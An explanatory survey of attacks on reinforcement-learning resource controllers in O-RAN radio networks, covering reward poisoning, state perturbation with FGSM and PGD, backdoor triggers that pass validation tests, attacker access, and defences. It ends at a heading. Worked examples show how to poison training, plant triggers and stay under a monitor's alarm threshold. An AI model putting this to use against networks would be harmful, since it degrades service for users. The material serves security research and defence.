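# Reward poisoning and backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning controllers in radio access networks

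## Learning controllers in radio access networks and three ways to attack them

A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network, chiefly base stations, that connects phones and other devices by radio. Many times a second, a base station must divide its limited spectrum among users with different needs. A video stream needs a high data rate, while a factory robot exchanges tiny messages that must arrive with almost no delay. Base stations have traditionally divided spectrum by fixed rules, but researchers now often use deep reinforcement learning agents instead. These programs use a neural network to learn by trial and error which division works best under which conditions.

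A learning controller, or agent, receives measurements from the base station and, while it learns, a score for each decision. An attacker who falsifies the measurements, which is called state perturbation, can mislead even a well-trained agent. Falsifying the score, called reward poisoning, makes the agent learn a bad rule. Falsifying both in selected training examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden response that stays inactive until a chosen signal appears. How long each attack does damage depends mostly on how the agent learns and whether it is still learning when the attack occurs.

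### The control loop

A resource block, or physical resource block (PRB), is the smallest unit of spectrum and time that a base station can assign. Operators can group users into slices, each a share of the network reserved for one kind of service. The usual slices are eMBB for broadband, URLLC for traffic that needs low delay and high reliability, and mMTC (or MTC) for machine traffic such as sensor readings. A slicing agent decides how many PRBs each slice gets.

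It does so in a loop. The base station reports key performance indicators (KPIs), network measurements such as throughput, signal quality and the amount of data waiting in its buffers. The agent reads them and chooses an allocation, which the base station applies. The next KPIs show how well the choice worked. Software turns that result into a single number, the reward, and the loop starts again.

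*How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) places the agent inside the base station. The other controllers in this section run on a separate platform in O-RAN, the open RAN architecture of an industry body, the O-RAN Alliance. According to *Understanding O-RAN* (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2022), a few vendors sold RAN equipment as all-in-one units, and operators could adjust little inside them. O-RAN addresses this by splitting the base station into parts that different vendors can supply and connecting them over standard interfaces.

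O-RAN also adds the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), a platform for running control software. The near-real-time RIC acts every 10 ms to 1 s and hosts control applications called xApps, which often come from third parties. The E2 interface carries measurements from the base stations to this RIC and control decisions back. A second, non-real-time RIC works on timescales above one second, and its duties include managing the machine learning models. One near-real-time RIC usually serves several base stations, so its decisions can affect hundreds or thousands of devices, as Polese and colleagues point out.

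Slicing is a common use of xApps. *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) lists several examples, including an xApp that uses deep Q-learning to keep delay low in URLLC slices and designs in which several xApps learn to coordinate. Polese and colleagues describe the life cycle of a slicing xApp. The operator collects KPIs into a large dataset, trains several candidate models on it, and compares them on unseen traffic. The operator then adds the models that pass to a catalogue, deploys one of them as an xApp, monitors it, and retrains it if performance drops.

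The O-RAN specifications forbid deploying an untrained model. Every model must first be trained offline, and training on the live network may only fine-tune it. This matters for the attacks because it means an O-RAN agent does most of its learning from stored data, before it controls anything, whereas the agent that Shi and colleagues study keeps learning for as long as it runs.

### How the agent learns

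The state is the agent's description of the network at a given moment, the action is what the agent chooses in response, and the reward scores the result. These vary considerably across three published controllers. One is the controller by Shi and colleagues. Another, from *Temporally Encoded Double DQN for Proactive PRB Allocation* (Delavari, Wu and Farooq, 2026), is an xApp for factories that shares PRBs between an eMBB and a URLLC slice. The third, from *How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025), is an xApp trained to serve three slices from a pool of 50 PRBs.

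| | Shi and colleagues | Delavari and colleagues | Lacava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs in | Base station | xApp | xApp |
| State | Which resource blocks are free; size and priority of the pending request | PRB share, throughput and backlog of each slice | A selection of the KPIs that the base station reports |
| Action | Assign blocks to a request | Raise, hold or lower the PRBs of each slice (nine combinations) | Pick one of 21 allocations, with 3 to 42 PRBs per slice |
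| Reward | Priority weights of the requests served | A score that combines delay, measured against a target, with PRB use | PRBs granted as a share of PRBs requested |

In both xApps, the reward comes from the same kind of measurements as the state, so an attacker who can tamper with KPIs while the agent learns may be able to change both together. The state and reward are more separate in the base-station agent, because the base station tracks its free blocks itself, while the reward depends on whether a transmission over the air succeeds.

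The policy is the rule the agent uses to map a state to an action, and it can be a table or a trained neural network. To improve it, the agent needs to estimate later rewards as well as the next one, since an allocation that earns a high reward now may leave a backlog that reduces later rewards. The value of an action in a given state, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. In this total, a reward $k$ steps after the current one is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35% of its size, and with $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts.

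Q-learning, the method that Shi and colleagues use, keeps a table with one value for each pair of state and action. After every step it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the difference between a new estimate of the action's value (the reward $r_t$ plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state) and the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate. An attacker could alter the reward $r_t$ to push the estimate up or down, or the observed state $s_t$ to change which table entry is updated.

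In a small example with invented numbers, a slice has either high or low demand, and the agent can give it 30 PRBs or 3. Under high demand, 30 PRBs earn a reward of 1.0 and 3 PRBs earn 0.1, because most of the traffic has to wait. Under low demand, 3 PRBs are best, because 30 would take capacity from other slices without any benefit. The discount factor is 0, which removes the second term in the bracket and makes each value a running average of the rewards for that choice. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the entry for "high demand, 30 PRBs" rises to 0.1 after one trial, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten, approaching 1.0. The agent learns to give 30 PRBs when demand is high and 3 when it is low.

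To find this out, the agent sometimes has to try the option that currently looks worse. A common scheme, epsilon-greedy exploration, picks a random action in a small fraction $\epsilon$ of steps (10% in the example) and the action with the highest value in the rest.

Tables are impractical when the state consists of many continuous measurements. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the value of every action. The network learns from past steps drawn at random from a store called the replay buffer, as described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Random drawing breaks up the similarity between consecutive steps, which stabilised the network's training, according to *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015).

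Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) directly, alongside a value estimate (the critic) that helps judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) restrains how far a single update can move the policy, while soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for keeping some randomness in the policy's actions.

Delavari and colleagues use a variant of DQN, and Lacava and colleagues use PPO. The details of the update differ, but the reward drives changes in the policy in all of these methods, so the reasoning in the small example broadly applies, though its exact numbers do not.

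### State perturbation

State perturbation, which some researchers call evasion, falsifies what the agent observes at run time and leaves the policy as it was. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, write down the mismatch in a form that fits any attack on live KPIs. The true state is $s_t$, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_t$, and the agent applies its policy $\pi$ to the sum:

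$$a_t = \pi(s_t + \delta_t)$$

The network's next state depends on the true state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, so the agent may choose an action that suits the reported conditions well but is wrong for the actual ones.

In the example, the attacker reports "low" when demand is high. The agent assigns 3 PRBs, which is the right response to low demand, so each false report reduces the slice's reward from 1.0 to 0.1. When the reports become accurate again, the agent immediately returns to assigning 30 PRBs because its table has not changed.

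An operator could spot this crude false report by comparing reported demand with the traffic in the buffers. Attackers can be subtler when the policy is a neural network. Lacava and colleagues review methods, first developed against image classifiers, that use the network's gradients to calculate which small change to the input will disturb the output most.

In a real network, the harm in the example can outlast the attack in two ways. First, in the model that Delavari and colleagues use, data that the base station fails to send stays in a queue and adds to the load of the next step, so users are still affected until the backlog clears, even though the agent is already choosing correctly. Second, if the agent is still learning during the attack, it records the reward under the wrong state. The 0.1 that it earned in high demand goes into the entry for "low demand, 3 PRBs" and lowers that value,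 so an attack on the observations alone can damage the policy too.

### Reward poisoning

Reward poisoning falsifies the reward during learning, so that the agent learns a worse policy or one that the attacker has chosen. The agent's observations can still be accurate. The attacker may not need access to any software, since jamming a resource block by radio is enough in the system that Shi and colleagues study. The request that was using the block fails, its reward falls to zero, and the agent takes this as evidence against the allocation. The reward is false in the sense that, although the request did fail, it misleads the agent about what the same allocation will earn once the jamming stops.

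Suppose that the attacker in the example subtracts 1.5 from the reward whenever the agent gives 30 PRBs under high demand, but does so only with probability $p$. The average reward for 30 PRBs becomes $1.0 - 1.5p$, while 3 PRBs still earn 0.1. The preferred action flips when

$$1.0 - 1.5p < 0.1, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.6.$$

Below that threshold, the attack lowers the learned value but, on average, does not change the agent's choice. Near the threshold, the outcome depends partly on chance, because a fixed learning rate keeps the estimate fluctuating around its average. A short run of falsified rewards can push the estimate below 0.1, and the agent then mostly stops trying 30 PRBs, so it rarely runs the trials that would have corrected the estimate.

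Suppose the attacker falsifies every reward for 30 PRBs ($p = 1$) until the learned value settles at −0.5, and then stops. The reward returns to 1.0, but the agent still prefers 3 PRBs, which has a learned value of 0.1. Each clean trial of 30 PRBs closes a tenth of the gap to 1.0, so its value rises from −0.5 to −0.35, −0.22, −0.09, 0.02 and 0.11, overtaking that of 3 PRBs on the fifth trial.

The agent needs five trials of 30 PRBs to recover, but it now picks 30 PRBs only when it explores at random. It explores in 10% of its decisions, and half of those random picks are 30 PRBs, so it makes one trial in every 20 high-demand decisions. Recovery therefore takes about 100 high-demand decisions on average, nearly all of which starve the slice. A near-real-time RIC would take between 1 and 100 seconds of high demand to make that many decisions.

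Corrupting the estimate takes less time than repairing it. Nine fully falsified trials lower it from the correct value of 1.0 to below 0.1, and a healthy agent completes those in about ten high-demand decisions because it chooses 30 PRBs nearly every time. An attacker who stopped there would do little lasting harm, because a single clean trial would restore the correct order. Recovery takes much longer when the attacker continues until the estimate is well below that of the alternative.

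The figure of 100 decisions applies only to this example, and several common design choices would increase it. With the 21 allocations available to the agent of Lacava and colleagues, the same exploration rule would take about 1,050 decisions to try one particular allocation five times. Delavari and colleagues reduce exploration as training proceeds, which is common practice, and at an exploration rate of 1% the two-action agent would need about 1,000 decisions. A replay buffer can also prolong the damage, because later updates can reuse the falsified rewards until newer experience displaces them. With a discount factor above 0, a false value also spreads to earlier states, because each update uses the value of the next state.

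The effect of an attack depends most on whether the agent is still learning. Shi and colleagues observe that an agent that keeps learning will recover by itself once the attack stops. But learning from new rewards also exposes the agent to the attack in the first place. A jammer cannot poison a policy after deployment if the operator trains it offline and then freezes it, as the O-RAN rules allow. If the training data was already poisoned, however, the frozen policy stays wrong until the operator retrains it on clean data.

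### Backdoors

A backdoor is a response that an attacker plants in a policy, during training or afterwards, and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is a particular pattern in the observations or events. To plant a backdoor during training, the attacker usually inserts the trigger into some of the training observations and changes the rewards there, so that the agent learns to connect the trigger with the attacker's chosen action. At run time the attacker has to make the trigger appear again, for instance by tampering with the KPIs sent over E2.

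Suppose one KPI field in the example can hold a marker, a value that almost never occurs in normal operation. The attacker inserts the marker into some high-demand training observations and, only there, subtracts 1.5 from the reward for 30 PRBs. The agent's table has separate entries for marked and unmarked states, and the falsified rewards change only the marked ones. The table below shows what the agent learns from clean training, from the reward poisoning described above with $p = 1$, and from the backdoor.

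| High demand | Action | Clean training | Reward poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | 30 PRBs | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| No marker | 3 PRBs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Marker present | 30 PRBs | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Marker present | 3 PRBs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every unmarked value in the backdoor column is correct. An operator who tests this agent on ordinary traffic, however varied, will see it give 30 PRBs under high demand and 3 under low demand, just as a clean agent would. The ordinary poisoned agent would fail the same test as soon as demand was high. Uddin and colleagues' definition of a backdoor policy requires it to match the best clean policy in every state that normal operation produces. O-RAN's validation step therefore offers little protection against a backdoor unless the test data happens to contain the trigger.

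When the attacker later puts the marker into a live KPI report, the agent assigns 3 PRBs even though the report still shows high demand. Researchers measure how reliably this works with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the policy takes the attacker's chosen action. In the example, the ASR is 100%, ignoring exploration. Inserting the marker falsifies live measurements, as state perturbation does. But a perturbation has to exploit weaknesses in a sound policy, while the trigger can be any pattern the attacker chose in advance, including one that contains no information about demand.

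Removing the marker restores normal behaviour at once, but the backdoor stays in the policy and the attacker can use it again. Continued learning does not readily remove it. Clean experience repaired the poisoned agent because high demand recurred often and the agent occasionally tried 30 PRBs. But a marked state almost never occurs unless the attacker produces it, so the entry of −0.5 can remain in the table indefinitely with no clean reward to correct it.

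The marked and unmarked entries are perfectly separate because they are stored in a table. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so training it to respond to a trigger can also change its behaviour on ordinary inputs. The attacker of a real xApp has to keep that side effect small, for example by limiting the poisoning budget, which is the share of training steps or observations that the attack alters. But if the budget is too small, there may be too few examples for the network to learn the trigger.

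## Who can reach the training data, the reward and the live measurements

To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training data, the training process or the finished model, and later needs access to the live inputs to insert the trigger. State perturbation requires access only to the live inputs, and reward poisoning only to the reward the agent learns from. In O-RAN, different parties control these points of access. One company may train the model on data that another collected, and the live measurements start in customers' phones and pass through base stations and a shared database before the agent reads them.

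*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) lists the parties that could attack machine learning in O-RAN and what each could read, change or know. The table below applies that approach to five attackers of a reinforcement learning agent. "Stored experience" means past steps kept for learning, in a dataset or a replay buffer.

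| Attacker | Training observations | Training rewards | Stored experience | Finished model | Live KPIs | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor that trains the xApp | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Those its own xApp handles | Before delivery, and in updates |
| Contributor to a shared dataset | In its own recordings | If the trainer computes them from those recordings | Its own recordings | No | No | Before training |
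| Malicious xApp on the same RIC | If the learner uses the shared database | If the reward comes from that database | If the operator keeps it there | Not if the RIC isolates its xApps | Yes, in the shared database | Operation, fine-tuning and retraining |
| Compromised phone or base station | If the learner uses its reports | If the reward depends on its reports | Indirectly, through false reports | Only if the agent runs in that base station | A phone's own reports, or those of all the base station's users | Data collection and operation |
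| Radio jammer | By distorting measurements | By making transmissions fail | Indirectly | No | By distorting measurements | Data collection and operation |

The vendor has the widest access. It chooses the training data, computes the rewards and delivers the weights, which it could also alter after training. Habler and colleagues assume that an outside model provider fully controls the training set, the training process and the model. However, their summary table lists the same provider as having only a phone's access, which fits a company that sells measurements better than one that trains policies. Even an honest vendor could be a source of attack if an outsider broke into its systems, as happened to the software company SolarWinds. The firms that supply the RIC's hardware or container software are in a similar position because they could reach everything that runs on it.

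The reward in Lacava and colleagues' xApp comes from two recorded KPIs, so a dataset contributor can alter the reward by editing those two columns, without changing the training code.

A malicious xApp can alter other xApps' inputs in the near-real-time RIC's database, which xApps read and write through the shared data layer (SDL) interface. Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, built such an xApp on a laboratory LTE/5G network. It altered the stored KPIs that another xApp used to detect interference, and that xApp's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 3.7%. The attacked xApp was a classifier, but a reinforcement learning agent that reads the same database would receive the same false values. Write access may be easy to get, because according to Grottendieck's *Security of xApps*, the RIC grants, without further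 checks, the permissions that each xApp requests in its registration file.

Phones and jammers can influence much less. *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues, 2024) traces the inputs of an xApp that decides which cell each phone should use. Phones measure the signal strength of nearby cells and report it to their base station, which passes the reports to the RIC. A jammer can distort these measurements with inexpensive radio equipment, but only for the phones it reaches and only to the extent its power allows. A compromised xApp can change the neural network's inputs directly.

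### Control of training and control of data

Lacava and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A strong attacker controls training, typically because the operator has outsourced it, and has full access to the model. A weak attacker can alter the data that the agent learns from but has no access to the model. The vendor is a strong attacker, and the other four in the table are normally weak ones.

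A strong attacker can test whether the backdoor works and adjust the poisoning until it does, while a weak attacker largely has to guess. Habler and colleagues describe how an attacker can guess better by training a substitute model on similar data and designing poisoned samples that work against it. The attacker relies on those samples also working against the real model. This removes the need to see the real model, but the attacker still has to get the samples into the training set.

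Attackers also differ in when they can intervene. In inner-loop poisoning, the attacker alters observations or rewards at each step during an episode (a complete run of training steps). In outer-loop poisoning, the attacker alters the record of the episode after it ends but before the agent learns from it. The delay helps the attacker because the value of an action includes later rewards, which are known by then.

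Suppose the attacker wants one action to appear to earn a discounted total of 1.0. The true reward at that step is 0.1, the two remaining rewards in the episode are 0.5 and 0.2, and the discount factor is 0.9. The true total is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.81 \times 0.2 = 0.712,$$

so the attacker has to add 0.288 to the first reward. An outer-loop attacker can calculate this exactly. An inner-loop attacker must set the first reward before the other two exist, so it has to predict them or add a fixed amount and hope that it is enough.

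A jammer or a compromised phone can only work in the inner loop, because it acts on events as they happen. A vendor can work in either loop. A dataset contributor sees its whole recording before handing it over, which gives it some of the outer-loop attacker's hindsight, but it does not see how the agent responds during training.

### What the offline-training rule prevents

Lacava and colleagues argue that the weak attacker is unlikely in O-RAN because the offline-training rule leaves few chances to tamper with an agent as it learns. They expect operators to buy many trained xApps from marketplaces, which makes the vendor route more likely, and they test only the strong attacker.

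The offline rule prevents jammers and compromised phones from influencing the initial training unless they were active when the training data was recorded. It works less well against people who contribute to datasets. Offline training needs a lot of recorded data, and an operator or vendor may well get some of it from outside. Lacava and colleagues mention an attacker who poisons an open dataset, and they train their own agent on a public one. Such a contributor is a weak attacker, because they alter the data without touching the model, but the offline rule does not stop them.

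If an operator retrains a deployed xApp on data from the live network, false KPIs from a malicious xApp or a compromised base station can end up in the training data for the next version of the policy. The same false KPIs could also cause the drop in performance that leads the operator to retrain.

The argument does not apply to agents that never stop learning, such as the base-station agent of Shi and colleagues. A jammer within range can act as a weak attacker at any time. O-RAN designs also allow online learning. In the pipeline that Habler and colleagues describe, the host that runs a deployed model is also responsible for updating it online.

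*Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (Riggio, 2026) describes a slower form of the problem on the non-real-time RIC, whose third-party applications are called rApps. These rApps send policies to the near-real-time RIC, and the platform refines its models according to the results. An rApp that misreports performance could gradually cause the platform to learn bad settings, even though no single policy would look wrong. Riggio claims that this damage would persist after the operator removed the malicious policy. The claim is plausible for a model that has learned from false results, but it rests on an illustrative scenario. His experiments measured how easily a monitor could detect biased policies and how much data an rApp could collect, but did not measure recovery.

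The vendor is probably the greater danger for an operator that buys finished xApps and freezes them. An operator that pools data from several sources or fine-tunes on live traffic also has to consider the weak attacker.

### Where a trigger can enter

Lacava and colleagues describe two places where an attacker can insert the trigger for an existing backdoor. One is the E2 interface. An attacker can tamper with KPIs there without access to the RIC, but has to know which xApp and model the RIC is running.

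O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) lists IPsec, a protocol that encrypts and authenticates network traffic, as the protection for E2. Where an operator uses it, an outsider cannot alter reports in transit without detection. But IPsec does not check whether a report was true when the base station sent it, so a compromised base station can still send a trigger. Some triggers might not require tampering. Lacava and colleagues include the number of connected users in one of their triggers, and an attacker with enough phones could perhaps produce the chosen number by connecting them.

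The other place is the shared data layer, which the KPIs reach after they leave E2. A malicious xApp, or an attacker with direct access to the RIC, can add the trigger to legitimate data and write the result to the database, where the backdoored xApp reads it. An operator could in principle discover the altered entry by comparing it with the original E2 report. If the attacker instead adds the trigger after the xApp has fetched the data, the database stays correct and this comparison would not detect the change.

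### What signing and vetting can establish

According to Chiejina and colleagues, a study of xApps by the O-RAN Alliance's security group covers attackers who change training or test data through a compromised data pipeline. The *Open RAN Security Report*, which the governments of Australia, India, Japan and the United States commissioned, lists the poisoning of machine learning as an open challenge.

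The O-RAN ALLIANCE specified security requirements for machine learning in 2024 (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2025). Its 2026 update lists data poisoning prevention, secure data sourcing and model integrity among the mandatory requirements. It also requires vendors to sign their applications and the operator's management platform to check the signatures. An operator that relies on an older edition may miss some of these requirements. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025), the European standards body's edition of the rules, reproduces version 9.1, while the Alliance had reached version 14.0 by February 2026. The ETSI edition has sections on xApps and package protection but none specifically on machine learning.

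A few months after that version appeared, Riggio wrote that O-RAN specifications do not require code signing for rApps. The Alliance's own list contradicts him and is the better source on what the Alliance requires, although some operators may not enforce the requirement. Riggio also criticizes the rules for not requiring vetting deep enough to find hidden malicious logic. The Alliance's plans partly support this criticism. The Alliance lists supply chain protections among the areas that need more specification, and the security assurance documents it plans for 2026 cover radio units, distributed units (another part of the base station) and the management platform, but not xApps.

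Better enforcement of signing would not solve the main problem, because a valid signature shows only that a file came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since they signed it. If a vendor deliberately trains a backdoor into a policy, or unknowingly trains on poisoned data, the signature will still be valid. Riggio acknowledges that a malicious publisher with a legitimate certificate would pass this check.

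Checks on running software have a similar limit. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) proposes repeatedly checking a running xApp's integrity with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the software. This can reveal changes made after installation, but not a backdoor that was already in the approved version, because the expected hash was computed with the backdoor included.

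Riggio also recommends code analysis, sandbox tests and monitoring of an application's decisions. Code analysis does little against a backdoor that exists only in a neural network's weights, and sandbox tests have the same weakness as O-RAN's validation step. Monitoring can catch the behaviour a backdoor causes, and Riggio measured how well it does so on an emulated non-real-time RIC. He had an rApp bias its service-quality settings by up to 20% of their normal range. He then compared its outputs with those of a benign rApp using KL divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, and set the alarm threshold at 0.10 bits.

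At a bias of 5%, the divergence stayed below 0.05 however many decisions the monitor examined. At 10%, it was 0.09 over 50 decisions and 0.31 over 200. At 15% and above, it exceeded 0.5 even over 50 decisions. By Riggio's own results, a monitor with a record of 200 decisions would raise the alarm at a bias of 10%, although he describes biases below about 12% as practically undetectable.

With a backdoor, such a monitor may have no bias to detect until the trigger appears. The change may then be large and easier to detect, but a near-real-time xApp takes between 2 and 200 seconds to make 200 decisions, and an attacker could remove the trigger before then.

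### Evidence from operating networks

The experiments in these studies took place in laboratories and emulators, and none attacked an operating network. Lacava and colleagues explain that they could not use a production network because any loss of performance would affect its subscribers. Their results, like those of Chiejina and colleagues, show what an attacker could do with the assumed access, but not how often real attackers obtain it.

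Riggio compared his threats with entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities, and found no rApp-specific entry for policy manipulation. He attributes this to a lack of security research on the non-real-time RIC and warns against reading it as evidence of low risk. Operators could also fail to recognise an attack. In one of his scenarios, an rApp slowly deprives a business slice of resources, and the operator blames seasonal growth in demand and starts planning for more capacity.

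## False measurements at run time: state perturbation of resource allocators

Researchers have tested state perturbation on two O-RAN controllers that use deep reinforcement learning, one that allocates resource blocks and one that assigns users to cells. Related experiments on other kinds of machine learning show how an attacker could attack a model without access to it, and how an operator might detect false reports.

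### Finding a harmful change

The attacker looks for a small change to the state that makes a fixed policy choose badly. In the notation used earlier, the attacker picks perturbations $\delta_t$ that make the agent's expected total reward as low as possible:

$$\min_{\delta_0,\delta_1,\ldots} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right], \quad a_t = \pi(s_t+\delta_t), \quad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \Delta.$$

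The last condition limits the change in any single KPI to $\Delta$. If each KPI is scaled from 0 to 1, $\Delta = 0.05$ lets the attacker change each one by up to 5% of its range. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) calls this model a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

Solving the full problem is hard, because a false report now affects which states the network reaches later. In practice, attackers usually take one decision at a time and look for the change that pushes the policy furthest from its normal choice. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step. It calculates the gradient of a loss $L$, which rises as the policy's output moves away from that choice, and shifts every KPI by the full amount allowed in the direction that increases the loss:

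$$\delta = \Delta \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_s L(s)\right).$$

Suppose that a neural network replaces the table in the earlier example, and that near the current state its value for 30 PRBs exceeds its value for 3 PRBs by

$$D = 2.0\,b - 1.0\,u - 0.5\,q - 0.38,$$

where $b$ is buffer occupancy, $u$ is throughput and $q$ is signal quality. With $b = 0.60$, $u = 0.50$ and $q = 0.40$, the margin $D$ is 0.12 and the agent gives the slice 30 PRBs. An attacker with a limit of 0.05 who lowers only the buffer reading reduces $D$ to 0.02, which changes nothing. FGSM also raises the other two readings by 0.05 each, and $D$ falls to −0.055. The agent now gives the slice 3 PRBs, although no reading has moved by more than 5% of its range.

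The attack works here because the state was close to the point where the agent chooses a different action. If the margin had been 0.9, as in the original table, the attacker would have needed to move every reading by about 0.26. A real neural network's gradient also changes with its input, so one large step can fail to change the action. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and moves any reading that has passed the limit back to it.

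Both methods need the model's gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. An attack that uses these weights is called white-box. A black-box attacker doesn't have them and has to use the gradient of a substitute model, called a surrogate.

### An attack on a resource allocator

*Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on an xApp that uses PPO to share resource blocks among eMBB, URLLC and machine-type slices. The xApp's training data came from 89 hours of experiments on Colosseum, a large wireless network emulator. The test network had four base stations and 40 users. The agent observes transmission rates, power, channel quality, queue lengths and the current allocation.

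In their scenario, the attacker controls compromised phones or uses software-defined radios to imitate phones. These devices report false channel quality, locations and resource requests, while jammers add noise to the measurements. The attack, which the researchers call policy infiltration, starts from the agent's normal decision and repeatedly changes the inputs along the gradient, with the change to each input limited to 0.01. It stops when the decision changes or after 1,000 rounds.

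| | No attack | FGSM | Policy infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| eMBB data rate (Mbps) | 3.39 | 3.01 | 2.36 |
| Machine-type data rate (Mbps) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| URLLC data rate (Mbps) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Successful block allocations | 52,511 | 40,834 | 9,473 |
| "Packet delivery rate" | 82.58% | 82.01% | 22.26% |

The paper reports losses of up to 40% in data rate and 77.74% in packet delivery, but both figures need care. The 40% is the URLLC slice's fall from 0.05 to 0.03 Mbps. Because these rates are rounded to one significant digit, the real loss could be anywhere from about 22% to 55%. The eMBB slice's loss of about 30% is more reliable. For the machine-type slice, the paper gives losses of 26% and 22%, but the printed rates allow at most 21%, however they were rounded.

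The 77.74% figure is 100 minus 22.26, which would be the drop only if every delivery had succeeded before the attack. The rate actually fell by 60 percentage points, or 73% of its original value. This rate is the share of attempted block allocations that succeeded, so it does not count data packets in the usual sense. That may help explain why successful allocations fell by 82% while data rates fell much less.

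A longer version of the study, *Efficient Adversarial Attacks Against DRL-Based Resource Allocation in Intelligent O-RAN for V2X* (2024), applies the attack to vehicle communications and adds PGD as a baseline. Policy infiltration delayed URLLC traffic by up to 2.5 ms, compared with 0.4 ms for PGD. This gap is surprising because the two attacks, as published, are very similar. Both follow the sign of the gradient over many rounds and clip the result to the same kind of limit. The difference may come from how the researchers configured each attack.

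The attack also requires more access than the scenario suggests. The longer version describes the attack as white-box in some places and black-box in others, but its algorithm uses the victim model's gradient, and the researchers do not report training a surrogate. Someone with a few fake phones would not normally have that gradient. The algorithm also adds its changes directly to the model's input, so the results show how the agent responds to false inputs, but not whether phones and jammers could produce those inputs by radio.

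Ergu and colleagues expect changes this small to go unnoticed, though they did not test a detector. An operator might still notice that most allocations were suddenly failing.

### Sending users to the wrong cell

The connection management xApp that Balakrishnan and colleagues attacked represents the network as a graph, with cells and phones as nodes and the quality of each radio link as the weight of an edge. A graph neural network, trained with deep Q-learning, scores each possible new connection, and the xApp picks the one with the highest score. Without an attack, its coverage rate (the data rate at the 5th percentile of users) was 54% higher than that of a simple rule that connects each phone to the cell with the strongest signal.

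The researchers designed the attack to crowd phones into the same large cell, because merely distorting the scores might do little harm. The xApp could switch to the second-best cell, which is often nearly as good. They converted the scores into probabilities and used PGD to maximise the probability that the xApp would send each phone to that large cell. Crowding phones into a few cells reduces each phone's share there and leaves other cells partly empty.

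They tested this on five simulated layouts, each with six cells and 50 phones. The most damaging version changed the neural network's inputs directly, as a compromised xApp could. Changes of about 6% of each input's range cut the coverage rate by 48% to 0.16 Gbps, below the 0.2 Gbps achieved by the strongest-signal rule, which uses no learned policy.

Jamming the phones' signal measurements did less damage, up to about 25%. With distortion limited to 9 dB, the loss was about 13% for a white-box attacker and 10% for a black-box attacker using a surrogate with the same architecture but randomly initialised weights. Hiding the weights in secure hardware, one of the defences the researchers discuss, would therefore not help much at this level of distortion. It would help more at higher levels, where the black-box attack did not scale as well. Attacking only some of the phones also caused harm.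 Distorting measurements by up to 20 dB reduced coverage by 15% when it affected 10 phones and by 22% when it affected 20.

The network's total capacity hardly changed during the attack, so an operator who monitored only total capacity would have missed it. The same tests do not show that the simple rule would resist a deliberate attack, because they used random noise on the rule and noise designed to mislead on the xApp. Under these conditions, the rule seemed more robust than the xApp, and its coverage rose as noise increased.

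### Training the policy to resist

Balakrishnan and colleagues tried two ways of making the xApp more robust to jamming. One was adversarial training, in which they trained the agent normally, then attacked its observations with PGD and fine-tuned it on the resulting experience. This teaches the agent which actions still earn good rewards when the measurements are wrong.

The other method, regularized training, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

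$$R(\theta) = \sum_s \max\left\{\max_{s' \in B(s)} \max_{a \neq a^*(s)} \left[Q_\theta(s',a) - Q_\theta(s',a^*(s))\right],\; -c\right\}.$$

Here $a^*(s)$ is the action the agent prefers in the true state $s$, and $B(s)$ contains every false state within the attacker's limit. The inner terms correspond to the false state in which another action comes closest to overtaking the preferred one, or overtakes it by the most. Training lowers the penalty by widening the preferred action's lead in that state. Once the preferred action leads by at least $c$ everywhere in $B(s)$, the penalty stops falling. In the example with three KPIs, such training could increase $D$ in the true state or make $D$ less sensitive to each reading.

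Under attack, regularized training and adversarial training both gave about 15% better coverage than the undefended model. The 15% is the improvement in the coverage rate itself, not the share of lost coverage that was recovered. Regularized training kept its advantage even at a distortion of 21 dB, but the adversarially trained model did no better than the undefended one at the highest noise levels.

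### Attacking without seeing the model

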